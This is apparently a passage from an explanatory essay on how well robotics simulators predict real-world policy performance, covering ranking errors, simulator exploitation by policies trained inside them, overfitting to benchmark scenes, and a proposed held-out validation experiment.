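Developers usually need a simulator for the second kind of comparison, because they can tell a policy that works from one that doesn't without it. If errors of this size follow a bell curve, the simulator would misrank two policies that differ by 5 points about 36 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.95 from an earlier study with widely spaced policies would not reveal this problem.

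The same caution applies when a study compares many tasks. Sedlacek and colleagues validated REALM with nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs, covering three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change. They found a strong correlation (p < 0.001), which is good evidence that simulated results partly predict real ones. But a correlation over seven tasks can be high because the simulator distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones, while a developer choosing a policy needs it to show which policies perform better.

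### Policies that find new errors in the test

Testers often adjust a simulator until its scores match the real results of the policies they already have. This can correct only the errors that affect those policies. A policy trained inside the simulator may exploit the remaining errors, and Yu and colleagues' exploitability gap measures this exploitation. For example, if the simulator draws every movable object slightly too bright, such a policy could learn to find objects by their brightness and then fail on the real robot.

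X Square Robot warns that developers can also tune a policy to a benchmark's fixed scenes or random seeds, though it does not measure how often this happens. Its own benchmark uses different simulated scenes for training and testing. All four policies did worse in the unfamiliar scenes, but by different amounts. When the task was to place objects beside a block, the company's own policy scored 92.5 percent in familiar scenes and 75 percent in unfamiliar ones, while π0.5 fell from 50 to 7 percent.

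Simulated results for a new policy can be wrong even if the policy does not exploit an error in the simulator. Kim and colleagues found that π0.5 tended to grasp objects from above and did better with mugs and bowls. CAP, a policy that used a different gripper, tended to grasp from the side and did better with bottles and apples. If a simulator handles contact from above accurately and contact from the side poorly, tests with the π policies alone will not reveal the problem.

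### An experiment on transfer

To measure whether agreement holds for new policies and changes, testers would have to set some of each aside while they adjust the simulator. They could use 12 policies from four families that differ in design and training data, including copies retrained with different random seeds, since these copies can learn to follow different cues. They would test each policy on the unaltered scene and under six visual changes, such as new lighting, table colours, backgrounds, shadows, camera noise and camera positions. Running 50 real trials for each combination would take 4,200 trials, nearly four times as many as in *A Practical Recipe*.

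The testers would then adjust everything they can, including the colours and the amount of fine-tuning, using only three of the families and four of the changes. Before looking at the remaining results, they would write down a predicted success rate for every combination of family and change. They would also set aside some trials of the familiar policies under the familiar changes, because a simulator always looks more accurate on the data used to adjust it. They would repeat the process, holding out a different family and different changes each time.

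If the average error is 5 points for familiar policies and 15 for new ones under the same changes, the testers need real trials for each new family of policies. If the error grows mainly with new kinds of change, accurate results for lighting changes are no reason to trust the simulator on background changes. Policies in one family are likely to share errors, so the confidence intervals should treat the family as the unit rather than the episode, though four families would still give only a rough estimate.

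A simulator should also be a better guide to how policies rank than the real results a developer already has. In *A Practical Recipe*, the real ranking with unfamiliar objects had a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the real ranking under visual changes, higher than any of the three simulators achieved. With five policies this could be luck, but it shows that a simulator can correlate well with reality and still add little to what a developer knows.

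Finally, the testers could measure the exploitability gap by training one more policy inside the finished simulator and running it on the real robot. If the gap is 40 points and the errors for the other policies are around 5 points, developers can use the simulator to compare policies trained elsewhere, but not to choose among policies trained in it.
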